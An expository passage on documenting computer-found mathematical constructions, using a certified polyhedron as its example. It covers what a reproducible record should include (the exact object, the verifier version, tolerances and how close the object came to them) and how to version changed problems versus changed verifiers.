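Schettini Gherardini published the data for the faces, the certificates, the source code of the certifier and the code that built the polyhedron, so anyone can run the certifier again. The paper also gives a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that shows whether two people have the same file. For a construction found by a search, a complete record would include:

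- the problem statement with all its conditions, and the submission instructions
- the object in whole numbers, fractions or full-precision decimals, with a note on how to read them
- the exact version of the verifier that accepted it, and the test objects
- every tolerance and guard, with its value and how close the object came to it

The last item lets readers judge whether a guard mattered. "The code required triangles of area at least 10⁻¹⁰, and the smallest had area 0.003" is much more informative than the threshold alone. For a failed search, the authors should report how many candidates each guard rejected and ideally rerun part of the search with looser guards.

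Anyone who later changes something should say whether they changed the problem or only the verifier. The format Kattis describes has separate fields for this. A small fix changes the version number but not the permanent identifier, while a significantly changed problem should get a new identifier. Replacing floating point with fractions would make a new version of the verifier. Adding "no four on a circle" would make a new problem, and the old records would count only if they also met the new condition.
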